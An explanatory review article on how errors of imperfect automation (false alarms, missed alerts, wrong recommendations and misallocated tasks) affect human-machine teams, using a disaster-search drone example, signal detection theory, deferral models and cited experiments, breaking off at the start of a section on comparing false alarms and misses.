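# Errors from imperfect automation in human-machine teams: false alarms, missed alerts, wrong recommendations and misallocated tasks

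## The errors and the terms used to describe them

Imperfect automation refers to machines that detect, advise, sort or act, and are sometimes wrong about the state of the world. Examples include smoke detectors, cockpit collision warnings and programs that mark suspicious spots on medical scans. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation broadly as any device or system that independently accomplishes a function a human used to carry out.

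Most such machines work beside a person who can check, overrule or ignore them. The two form a joint human-machine system, or team, and the team's final decision is what counts. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, require a team to have at least one human and one machine with a common set of goals, and they note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure its performance. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), trace the study of a person and an alarm as one team back to 1964. Researchers have worked since then on the problem that a machine's errors change what the person does, so the team can fail in ways that neither partner would alone.

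### A drone operator and a target detector

A drone search after an earthquake can illustrate all of these errors. One operator supervises several drones that film the ruins, while software searches the pictures for people. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) built a simulation of such a search in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*. Their detector is a neural network, a program that learns from labelled pictures. It draws a box around anything that may be a person and attaches a confidence score. Other researchers had found that such detectors did well on benchmark pictures but, in the field, mistook rocks and tree limbs for people and missed real victims. Barr and colleagues saw similar problems in their own preliminary tests, so they required the operator to approve every suspected target.

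Their system uses two alert thresholds, where a threshold is the amount of evidence a detector needs before it signals. If the score exceeds the higher threshold, the drone stops and alerts the operator. If it exceeds only the lower one, the drone scans the spot again and sends an alert that expires, which the operator may look at if there is time. If the new scan doesn't raise the score, the drone dismisses the detection and moves on. Separate software assigns areas to drones, and an advising agent suggests actions to the operator. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) describes a similar military arrangement, in which the machine searched for targets in parallel with the operator of a simulated unmanned aircraft.

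A false alarm occurs when, for example, the detector signals a person but the box contains a rock. Some writers use the separate term "nuisance alarm" for a signal that annoys because it ignores the context. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* uses the term this way. An example would be a detector that correctly finds a person but keeps finding the same rescue worker.

A miss, or missed alert, occurs when the detector gives no alert for a target that is present, such as a victim half under rubble. Misses and false alarms seldom do equal harm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that on a driverless train, a miss can end in a fatal collision, while a false alarm may only cause needless braking. A single picture can contain both errors, with a box around a rock and an unmarked person a few metres away. This combination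 may be more harmful than it seems, because the box draws the operator's eye to the wrong place.

A wrong recommendation is an error about what to do. For example, the advising agent might suggest flying higher to cover more ground, when a person seen from that height is too small for the detector to find. A recommendation is harder to judge than a false alarm such as a box drawn around a rock, which somebody can check by walking over to look. Whether a recommendation is right also depends on how bad a slower search is compared with an overlooked victim. The agent's built-in weights may differ from the operator's, so the two can disagree even when neither has made a factual mistake.

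Task allocation is the decision about which partner does which task. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) defines it in terms of each partner's capabilities. Allocation goes wrong if the team leaves dense forest to the detector when the operator would see more there, or if the operator spends an hour searching open desert that the detector could have handled. Allocation can also happen case by case, when the software hands a case to the person, which researchers call deferral. If the drone dismisses a weak detection that was in fact a victim, the software has failed to defer a case that it should have, and nobody has looked at the picture.

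The last failure is an inaccurate team decision, in which the operator, for example, sends rescuers to a rock or marks ground as clear when someone is lying there. Each of the other four failures can, but does not always, lead to such a decision.

### Counting what the detector gets right and wrong

Comparing the detector's output with the truth gives four possible outcomes. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) lists them as hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The invented counts below are for a detector that has examined 1,000 patches of ground, 20 of which contain a person.

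| | Person present | No person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector signals | 18 hits | 98 false alarms | 116 |
| Detector is silent | 2 misses | 882 correct rejections | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event is present, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, here 18 of 116, or about 16%. The detector finds nine victims in ten and raises an alarm over only one empty patch in ten, but about five in six of its alarms are false because the base rate is so low. If 500 of the 1,000 patches contained a person, the same detector would produce 450 hits and 50 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would be 90%. Silence also has a predictive value. In the table, 882 of the 884 patches without an alarm are empty, so the detector's silence is much more reliable than its alarms.

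Authors use "false alarm rate" both for the share of empty patches that set off an alarm (10% here) and for the share of alarms that are false (84%).

Experiments often have much higher base rates than the work they simulate. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots 80 encounters with other aircraft, of which 46 were conflicts. In one version, the alert caught 36 of the conflicts, missed 10, and gave 10 false alarms. In another, with a lower threshold, it caught 42, missed 4, and gave 16 false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, whereas better sensitivity, the detector's ability to tell events from non-events, can reduce both. Designers of safety equipment tend to set thresholds very low to miss as few events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. When events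 are rare, this approach produces many false alarms.

### Machine errors and team errors

The detector in the table made 100 errors, but these are not yet errors of the team, because the operator still has to check the alarms and, if time allows, the pictures without alarms. Suppose the operator then decides as follows (these counts are also invented).

| What the detector did | Operator reports a person | Operator reports nobody |
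|---|---|---|
| 18 hits | 16 correct | 2 victims overlooked |
| 98 false alarms | 5 false reports | 93 correct |
| 2 misses | 1 correct | 1 victim overlooked |
| 882 correct rejections | 3 false reports | 879 correct |

The team makes 11 errors. Six are machine errors that the operator let through, five false alarms and one miss. In the other five cases the machine was right, but the operator dismissed two true alarms and reported three people who were not there. A score for the detector alone would leave out those five errors and include 94 machine errors that the operator stopped.

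Whether the operator improved the results depends on how serious each kind of error is. The detector alone would have sent rescuers to 98 empty patches and overlooked two victims. With the operator, the false call-outs fall to eight and the overlooked victims rise to three. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a model of a computer-security team, where software flags possible attacks and a human analyst reviews some or all of the alerts. As the analyst's capacity grows from 12% of the alerts to all of them, the probability that a false alarm leads to action drops from 0.126 to 0.007, but the probability of detecting an attack also drops, from 0.971 to 0.885. The software detects 98.4% of attacks and the modelled analyst recognises 90% of the true alerts, so with full review the probability of detection is 0.984 × 0.90, or about 0.885. Because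 the analyst's performance is assumed, the calculation can't show how real analysts behave, but it does show how human review can remove true alerts along with false ones.

These categories exclude some failures, such as an operator's input mistakes. If the operator types in the wrong coordinates, the drones will search the wrong valley without any error of detection or advice. The boundary is not always clear. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers have defined automation failure both too narrowly and too broadly, and they use aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. A detector may work exactly as designed on pictures from a broken camera, but its output is still wrong about the world, so it makes sense to count it as a machine error.

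### Compliance and reliance

An operator can depend on a detector through compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, or reliance, which means taking the machine's silence to mean that all is well. The psychologist Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and his *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) treats the two as separate forms of response to a warning system. In the drone example, compliance shows in how quickly the operator turns to an alert and how often a report follows, while reliance shows in how little the operator looks at the video when no alert is on.

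The distinction between compliance and reliance is useful because the two machine errors should affect different behaviour. False alarms should reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses should reduce reliance, since an operator who has seen the detector miss a victim will go back to watching the video and neglect other work. This separation has to be tested by experiment, and Dixon and colleagues concluded that it is not so clean.

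Authors define compliance and reliance differently. Wickens and Colcombe describe them as states of mind and use "dependence" for both together. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, define them strictly as observable behaviour, arguing that trust is a poor guide to what people do, since operators have reported high trust in a machine and then switched to manual control. The behavioural definition is more practical because a video log can show whether an operator checked the picture but not what the operator felt.

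Much of the writing on AI uses "reliance" more loosely, for following any advice from a machine. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), for instance, uses "over-reliance" for experts' acceptance of events that the AI had wrongly marked. In Meyer's terms, that would be too much compliance. This looser usage has produced two terms that are now common, "overreliance" for following wrong advice and "underreliance" for rejecting correct advice. A reader who meets "reliance" in a paper therefore has to check whether it refers to what people do when the machine signals something or when it doesn't.

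### Which part of the work the machine takes over

False alarms and wrong recommendations come from different stages of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting.

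The drones gather information by flying the search pattern and taking pictures. An error at this stage leaves a strip of ground unphotographed. The detector cannot find a victim there, and anyone who takes the lack of an alert to mean that the ground is clear will miss the victim too. The neural network then analyzes the pictures, and false alarms and misses in the ordinary sense arise at this stage. If software also chooses what to do, by ranking possible actions or dividing the ground among the drones, it can make wrong recommendations or misallocate tasks. At the acting stage, the drone itself stops, turns or abandons a detection, and an error may take effect before the operator notices it.

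Each stage can also be automated to different degrees. An agent may propose a new altitude and wait for approval, or change the altitude unless the operator objects within ten seconds. If the altitude is wrong, the second arrangement gives the operator much less time to catch the mistake. The framework is good for classifying errors, but researchers dispute how well it predicts what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in industrial settings, accept a colleague's point that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

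### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley's older terms, proposed in 1997, describe the whole relationship between people and a machine rather than single responses. Use is an operator voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring properly or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain.

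In the control room, misuse would be confirming each box without looking at the picture. Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence, can lead to this. Disuse would be muting the alerts. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they put much of the blame on designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. The table above, with five false alarms for every true one, is an example. Abuse would be adding drones until the operator can no longer examine the alerts, while still requiring the operator to approve each one.

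"Misuse" and "disuse" imply that the operator made a mistake, and they do not correspond exactly to compliance and reliance. An operator who ignores alarms but never checks the video when the detector is silent both disuses and misuses the same detector. Judging the operator's choice also requires a standard. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes both to a poor choice between the machine and manual control, for example because the operator misjudged how useful each would be. By that standard, muting a detector that is worse than the naked eye is not disuse.

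### The kinds of evidence

Theory can be used to work out what an ideal operator would do with a detector of known quality, but not whether real operators come close. Controlled experiments can measure what real operators do. They can also establish cause, because the experimenter sets the machine's errors and knows the correct answer in every case. However, the sessions are short, the tasks are artificial and the events occur far too often, and Jamieson and Skraaning want the field to move toward the problems of real operating environments. Pooling many experiments can reveal a pattern too faint to detect in any one of them, but the results are still limited by whatever artificiality the experiments share. Records from systems in everyday use involve real stakes and real base rates, but they often do not show what the correct answer was when nobody acted, and the effects of other workplace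 changes can be mistaken for effects of the machine. Accident investigations trace one chain of events closely enough to prove that a failure can happen and to suggest how. They cannot be used to estimate how often it happens because, according to the National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, investigations typically begin after something has gone wrong and few efforts examine what goes right. According to the same source, people are often blamed for the brittleness of the systems they operate.

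## What theory predicts about alarms, advice and the division of tasks

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Five in six of the drone detector's alarms were false because so few patches of ground contained a person. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the exact relation. Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate (the share of events that set off the alarm) and F the false alarm rate (here always the share of non-events that set it off). True alarms make up a share pH of all cases, and false alarms a share (1 − p)F, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is:

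PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

If an event occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, and a detector catches 95% of events but also sounds in 5% of non-events, only about 1.9% of its alarms are true. In 100,000 cases, the 100 events produce 95 true alarms and the 99,900 non-events produce 4,995 false ones, for a total of 5,090 alarms.

Even if the detector caught every event, the share of true alarms would rise only to 2.0%. Halving the false alarm rate instead would nearly double the share, to 3.7%, but for half of the alarms to be true, the detector could sound in at most about one in 1,050 non-events. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars. Engineers had by then developed warning systems with high detection rates and low false alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that most warnings would still be false.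 Experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings.

As with the drone detector, silence is far more reliable than an alarm, since only about one silent case in 19,000 contains an event. The alarms are still useful because each one raises the probability of an event from 0.1% to 1.9%. If a check takes ten seconds and a miss can kill someone, it may be sensible to check all 5,090 alarms.

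### Sensitivity and the best threshold

Signal detection theory describes how a detector produces hits and false alarms. It treats the evidence in each case as a single number, such as the drone software's confidence score. Scores for non-events form a bell curve around a low average, and scores for events form one around a higher average. The two curves overlap, so some rocks score higher than some victims. A threshold turns this evidence, which varies by degree, into a yes or a no, as Swets (1992) explains in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*.

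Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, assuming that both curves have the same spread. Researchers calculate it from the hit and false alarm rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The drone detector, with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a d′ of 5 as nearly perfect. The detector with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 3.29. It would need a d′ of about 4.75 to still catch 95% of events and have half of its alarms be true at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Few designers can achieve that, so in practice they have to choose a threshold based on which errors they will accept.

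The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the consequences of each outcome:

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

β is a likelihood ratio, the number of times more often events than non-events produce a given score. The detector should signal whenever this ratio exceeds β*. The factor (1 − p)/p is the odds against the event, so the rarer the event, the stronger the evidence must be. The numerator of the other fraction is what is at stake when there is no event, which is the difference between correctly staying silent and raising a false alarm. The denominator is what is at stake when the event is present. If misses become more costly, β* falls and the detector should signal on weaker evidence.

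The National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) derives the same rule for medical screening tests. For people who score exactly at the best cutoff, the expected burden of false positives equals that of false negatives. Moving the cutoff either way would add more harm than it removed.

The table below applies the formula to the drone detector, with 20 victims in 1,000 patches. For simplicity, errors carry penalties and correct outcomes have a value of zero.

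| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β* | Victims detected (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 76% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 14.9 | 28 | 35% |
| 49 | 1 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 500 | 0.098 | 19.7 | 347 | 5% |

The detector's original setting, with 98 false alarms, is exactly right if overlooking a victim is 49 times as bad as searching an empty patch. If overlooking a victim is 500 times as bad, which seems plausible for a human life, the detector is too strict. If both errors were equally bad, the best setting would overlook about twelve of the twenty victims. A large number of false alarms therefore does not show that a designer ignored the base rate, as Parasuraman and Riley suspected designers often do. The designer may have considered it and judged misses to be much worse than false alarms.

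All of this assumes that every case either is or isn't an event. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the standard theory makes this assumption. Real events often come in degrees. In the cockpit simulation run by Wickens and Colcombe, an aircraft predicted to pass at 3 miles was a conflict and one at 4 miles was not, so an alert for the latter counted as a false alarm even though a pilot might have wanted it.

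### Why the best alarm on its own may be wrong for the team

In a team, an alarm only leads a person to look, but the formula for β* treats the alarm as if it made the final decision. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the person as two detectors that share some of their noise. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best detection and false alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold doesn't give the best performance for the whole system, which also depends on how the person monitors. They concluded that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could bring large gains.

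The drone detector illustrates why. Suppose the operator has time to check 40 alerts, recognises every victim in the pictures checked, and cannot see how strong the evidence behind each alert is. At the setting that gives 116 alarms, the operator checks about a third of them and finds 6.2 of the 20 victims on average. At the stricter setting, which gives 43 alarms, the operator checks nearly all of them and finds 13.9. The stricter detector misses three more victims, but the team finds more than twice as many. At the loosest setting, where the detector alone detects nearly everyone, the team finds 2.2. If the operator had time for 400 checks, the order would reverse, and the loosest setting would be best, with 19.7 victims found. The best threshold therefore depends on how many alerts the operator can check.

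This example also depends on the operator picking alerts at random. If the software showed the operator its confidence scores, the operator could check the 40 highest-scoring alerts and would find between 14 and 15 victims at any of the three looser settings.

In the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 and Bartlett and McCarley describe, an operator who also has their own evidence sets one threshold after an alarm and another after silence. The formula for β* still applies, but the probability of an event given the machine's response replaces the base rate. After a drone alarm, the odds against a victim are 98 to 18, or about 5.4 to 1. After silence, they are 882 to 2, or 441 to 1. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, β* is 1/9 after an alarm and 9 after silence. The operator should therefore require evidence 81 times as strong, measured as a likelihood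 ratio, to report a victim after silence as after an alarm.

The threshold also affects the operator's other work. According to Wickens and Colcombe, a lower threshold lets the operator rely more on the alarm's silence, which frees attention for other tasks, but it also produces more alarms that interrupt those tasks. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. Wickens and Colcombe also take from Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. This requirement conflicts with the usual practice of setting thresholds low for safety.

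### How much a second source of evidence can add

If the person and the machine have independent evidence, there is a limit to how well they can do together. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out this limit for groups of any size. For a person with sensitivity d′h and a machine with sensitivity d′m, it is:

d′team = √(d′h² + d′m²)

To reach it, the team adds the two partners' evidence, weighting each partner's in proportion to that partner's d′. A person with a d′ of 1.5 and a machine with a d′ of 2.0 make a team with a d′ of √(1.5² + 2.0²), or 2.5. If events and non-events are equally common and equally important, the person alone is right 77% of the time, the machine alone 84% and the team 89%.

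Bartlett and McCarley compare this ideal with six less efficient ways of combining judgments. The table shows what their formulas give for the same two partners, assuming equal odds and no bias in either partner's own judgments.

| How the team decides | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights both partners' graded evidence ideally | 2.50 | 89% |
| Weights both partners' graded evidence equally | 2.47 | 89% |
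| Person adjusts their threshold ideally after a yes/no alarm | 2.27 | 87% |
| Reports an event if either partner does | 2.19 | 81% |
| Always follows the machine | 2.00 | 84% |
| Follows the machine in 84% of cases, chosen at random, and the person in the rest | 1.91 | 83% |
| Tosses a coin when the partners disagree | 1.74 | 81% |

The exact weights matter little when the partners are of similar quality. But if the person's d′ were 0.5 and the machine's 2.5, equal weighting would give 2.12, which is worse than the machine alone. If the machine is more accurate than the person, following it in a random 84% of cases, the share in which it is right, is always worse than following it every time. If the team reports an event whenever either partner does, its d′ is fairly high but it makes few correct decisions, because it raises too many false alarms for a situation in which misses and false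 alarms are equally bad.

A yes/no alarm sounds the same for a score just above the threshold as for one far above it, so the person can't tell a doubtful alarm from a near-certain one. In the table's example, a team with a yes/no alarm keeps about half of the possible improvement over the machine alone. A graded alarm could recover at most the other half, and only if people used the extra information perfectly.

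Evidence is seldom independent, because the person and the machine often look at the same picture. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives the ideal performance of a group whose members' judgments are correlated. For two partners with correlation ρ, his formula reduces to:

d′team = √[(d′h² + d′m² − 2ρ d′h d′m) / (1 − ρ²)]

The same cases tend to mislead both partners when their noise is correlated, as when a shadow looks like a person to both the software and the operator. With a correlation of 0.5, the team's d′ falls from 2.5 to about 2.1, hardly better than the machine's own 2.0. At 0.75 it is 2.0, so the person adds nothing despite being right 77% of the time. A designer might therefore improve the team more by adding a heat camera that makes different mistakes than by choosing a slightly more accurate program that uses the same pictures.

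### When people count shared evidence twice

An ideal team never does worse than its better member, even when their evidence overlaps, because it can give redundant evidence less weight. A person may fail to make this adjustment. If an operator thinks a shape looks human and the detector then marks it, the operator may treat the mark as independent confirmation, even though both judgments came from the same shadow. Economists call this correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models its effect on a team.

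In their model, the evidence about a case consists of many small cues. The person and the machine each see some of them, and the overlap λ is the share of the machine's cues that the person also sees. Each partner's capability is proportional to the number of cues it sees and equals half the square of its d′. The person takes a weighted sum of the two sets of evidence and decides based on its sign. The weights depend on the person's awareness and trust. Awareness is how much of the overlap the person takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Trust, t, multiplies the machine's evidence. An ideal reasoner has awareness and trust both equal to 1.

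For a person with no awareness, the model has two boundaries, both stated as multiples of the person's own capability:

Lower boundary = (t + 2λ − 2) / t

Upper boundary = [2t − 1 + √((2t − 1)² + 8tλ)] / (4tλ)

Kong and colleagues divide the machine's capability into three regions: impairment, below the lower boundary, where the person does best alone; complementarity, between the boundaries, where the team does best; and automation, above the upper boundary, where the machine does best alone. The lower boundary is above zero only if λ is greater than 1 − t/2, so when trust is 1, a machine can make the person perform worse only if more than half of its evidence is redundant.

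Suppose a person is right 76% of the time and has a trust of 1. If half of the machine's cues are redundant, the team outperforms either member alone as long as the machine is less than about 82% accurate. A more accurate machine should work alone. If 90% of the cues are redundant, the team outperforms either member alone only when the machine is between 73.6% and 76.8% accurate. As the share of redundant cues rises, this range shrinks from both ends, and it disappears when all of the cues are redundant.

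In this model, a more accurate machine can also make the team less accurate. With 90% overlap, a machine that only guesses adds no evidence, so the person stays at 76.0%. A machine that is 65% accurate adds some evidence, but nearly all of it repeats what the person knows. Counting that evidence twice amplifies the person's errors and lowers the team's accuracy to 75.1%. The machine must reach 73.6% accuracy before its new information makes up for the double counting. The loss here is less than one percentage point, but it would reach about 2.7 points if the person's trust were 2. Large losses in the model require both a lot of overlap and too much trust.

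A person who gives the machine too little weight is partly protected against redundant evidence. But they also waste the evidence of a good machine, so the machine overtakes the team sooner as it improves. Kong and colleagues conclude that a trust of 1 isn't always the best target for people who neglect overlap. They recommend training machines to supply what the person lacks, since reducing overlap improves the team even if the machine gets no more accurate.

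A test of the model used ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across the 2,199 usable paired answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% without help to 82.4% with it. Workers gave the AI only about 29% of the ideal weight. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for workers using it, which put GPT-4o in the automation region. Llama alone was right 78.7% of the time and its users 79.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

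These results fit the model's account of when a machine surpasses its partner, but they don't test the claim that a better machine can do harm. With trust as low as 0.29, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 0.86, and the estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The data also ruled out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely, but couldn't show how aware of it they were.

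In a further simulation, Kong and colleagues replaced workers' choices, wherever worker and AI disagreed, with the answer more likely to be right given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The workers had read Llama's answers and could sometimes see that the reasoning was bad, which neither the rule nor the model takes into account.

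### From lists of abilities to case-by-case deferral

Instead of judging the same cases, the person and the machine can divide the cases between them. The best-known early guide to doing so is a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, while machines are better in speed, force, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. Designers could use the list to assign each function to whichever partner was better at it.

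Nehemiah Jordan objected to the comparison itself in 1963, arguing that people and machines are complementary, so designers should ask how they can work together instead of which is better. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods added that giving a function to a machine creates new tasks for the person, such as monitoring the machine, and changes the old ones. The list is also dated, since software now does much of the pattern recognition that Fitts's group assigned to people.

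*Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025), a review of 17 recent studies, shows traces of both views. It still describes people as good at understanding context and machines as good at processing large amounts of data, much as Fitts did. But several of the frameworks it covers reassign tasks during the work according to the operator's workload or trust, or the level of risk. Several of these frameworks had been tested only in simulation.

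A more basic weakness of a fixed assignment is that a machine can be better than a person at most cases of a task and worse at the rest. Deferral addresses this by assigning each case separately. The machine estimates the expected loss if it decides the case and the expected loss if the person does. It refers the case to the person if the second figure, plus the value of the person's time, is lower than the first.

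Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, developed this rule for a radar operator who labels objects as hostile or not. In one of their examples, a false alarm costs 8, a miss costs 12 and each referral costs 0.5. If the machine believes an object is hostile with probability p, deciding "not hostile" has an expected cost of 12p and deciding "hostile" has an expected cost of 8(1 − p). Suppose the operator catches 87% of hostile objects and gives false alarms on 4.6% of the others, which are the rates Kaza and colleagues report for someone who follows their instructions perfectly. The expected cost of a referral is then:

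0.5 + 8 × 0.046 × (1 − p) + 12 × 0.13 × p

This is lower than the machine's own best cost when p is between about 8% and 78%. The machine should refer these doubtful cases to the operator and decide the clearer ones itself. The range would be narrower if the operator's time were more expensive.

How much a team gains from deferral depends on how well the machine identifies the cases it should refer to the person. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The machine is right in 97% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, while the person is right in 88% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. A sorter, which might be the machine's own confidence score, sends the cases it labels easy to the machine and those it labels hard to the person.

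| Who decides | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 776 | 120 | 896 |
| Person decides everything | 704 | 160 | 864 |
| Perfect sorter | 776 | 160 | 936 |
| Sorter mislabels 20% of each kind | 762 | 152 | 914 |
| Sorter mislabels 50% of each kind | 740 | 140 | 880 |

A perfect sorter gains 40 correct decisions over the machine alone. If the sorter mislabels the same percentage of easy and hard cases, each percentage point reduces that gain by 1.12 decisions, so the gain is gone at about 36%. Beyond that, the team does worse than the machine alone, even though the person is better at hard cases. Mislabelled easy cases cause most of the loss because there are so many of them. The same calculation applies when a person chooses what to hand to the machine, although it takes experiments to find out how people actually choose.

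Sorting errors also take up more of the person's time. With a perfect sorter, the person makes 200 decisions to gain 40 correct answers, or five decisions for each. When the sorter mislabels 20% of cases, the person makes 320 decisions to gain about 18 correct answers, or about 18 decisions for each.

### When referrals overload the person

The example above assumes that the person is equally accurate whether they decide ten cases or three hundred. Suppose instead that each case beyond the first 100 lowers their accuracy on all of them by 0.1 percentage points. With a perfect sorter and all 200 hard cases referred, the person is now right in 70% of them, and the team gets 916 cases right instead of 936.

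Referring only 150 of the hard cases would be slightly better, with a total of 918.5. Referring any of the remaining 50 would not raise the total, even though the person is still right 75% of the time at that point and the machine only 60%. Another referral would also make the person a little worse at the 150 cases already referred, and this loss cancels the gain.

Overload makes sorting errors much more damaging, because a sorter that mislabels easy cases also adds to the person's workload. With 20% mislabelling, the person receives 320 cases and the team's total drops to 843, compared with 914 when accuracy was constant. The team now does worse than the machine alone once the sorter mislabels more than about 6% of each kind of case, down from 36%.

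Kaza and colleagues include this effect in their rule. For each possible number of referrals, the software calculates how much each case would benefit from the person's judgment at that workload, selects the cases that would benefit most, and adds up their benefits. It then chooses the number of referrals with the highest total. To measure how workload affects accuracy, the researchers gave participants 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to classify in two minutes. The results fitted reasonably well with a simple model in which a person classifies ten objects properly and labels any others at random. Under that model, someone with 15 objects catches about 75% of the hostile ones and gives false alarms on about 20% of the non-hostile ones. In the earlier cost example, the range of probabilities worth referring would shrink from 8–78% to 20–63%.

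They then compared their rule with "blind" allocation, which sent the person seven randomly chosen objects in each round of 30. With 14 participants, the new rule led to clearly lower costs, but random selection is a weak baseline. In simulations, they also tested a policy that always referred the same number of cases, chosen by expected benefit, and it did almost as well as the full rule. Most of the improvement there came from choosing the right cases rather than from adjusting how many the person received.

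### What the models assume about people

The contingent criterion model requires operators to know roughly how often alarms are true and to adjust their own threshold to match. Bartlett and McCarley report that people's responses in earlier experiments shifted in the right direction but not far enough. They add that this pattern doesn't prove people adjust a threshold, because a tendency to agree with the machine for any reason would produce it. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment has to compare the team's overall sensitivity with the sensitivity each strategy would produce.

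The formulas for combined sensitivity also assume that people look just as carefully when they have a machine to help them. If the person in the earlier example looked less carefully and their d′ fell from 1.5 to 1.0, the team's best possible d′ would drop from 2.5 to 2.24. In Sorkin's experiments, participants put less effort into their own judgments as their group of human colleagues grew, but not when the colleagues were simulated. Sorkin suggests that a sense of shared responsibility may explain the difference. Whether people treat a real alarm system more like a human colleague or a simulated one is an open question that can't be answered from the formulas.

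Researchers also disagree about how well people combine evidence. Sorkin found that the weights participants gave to simulated partners were close to ideal. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who worked with a single aid that was 93% reliable, fell well short of the ideal. In the 127-person experiment reported in *Leaving money on the table*, performance was furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. If that holds generally, theory will overestimate the benefit of reliable aids more than that of less reliable ones.

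Deferral rests on its own assumptions. Kaza and colleagues assume that operators judge a referred case only on what they see, without considering that the machine was uncertain about it. An operator who does consider this might become more cautious, or might suspect a threat in every referral. Their model also treats the two partners' observations as independent once the true answer is fixed, so a case that is hard for the machine is no harder than usual for the person. But blurred pictures are likely to be hard for both. In the example with 1,000 cases, the entire gain from deferral comes from the person being right in 80% of the hard cases, compared with 60% for the machine. If the person were also right in only 60%, deferral would gain nothing, even if the cases were sorted perfectly.

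## Experiments with false alarms and missed alerts

Researchers deliberately build alarms that make errors. They use them to study how people respond to an imperfect alarm and how its errors affect the rest of their work.

### The standard design

Most laboratory studies of alarms give each participant two tasks at once. The main task, usually keeping a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick, needs constant attention. The other is to watch for an event, such as a gauge leaving its safe range, with the help of an alarm. The experimenters decide beforehand when the alarm will be wrong, so they can vary the number and kind of errors while keeping everything else the same.

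The main task is there to discourage people from watching the gauge all the time and ignoring the alarm, since every look at the gauge makes their tracking a little worse. Researchers can therefore estimate compliance from how fast and how often people respond when the alarm sounds, and reliance from how well they track, or where they look, while it is silent.

The simplest account predicts that false alarms lower only compliance and misses lower only reliance. If that is right, a person whose alarm often sounds falsely but never misses an event should track as well while the alarm is silent as someone with a perfect alarm.

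### False alarms and misses compared directly

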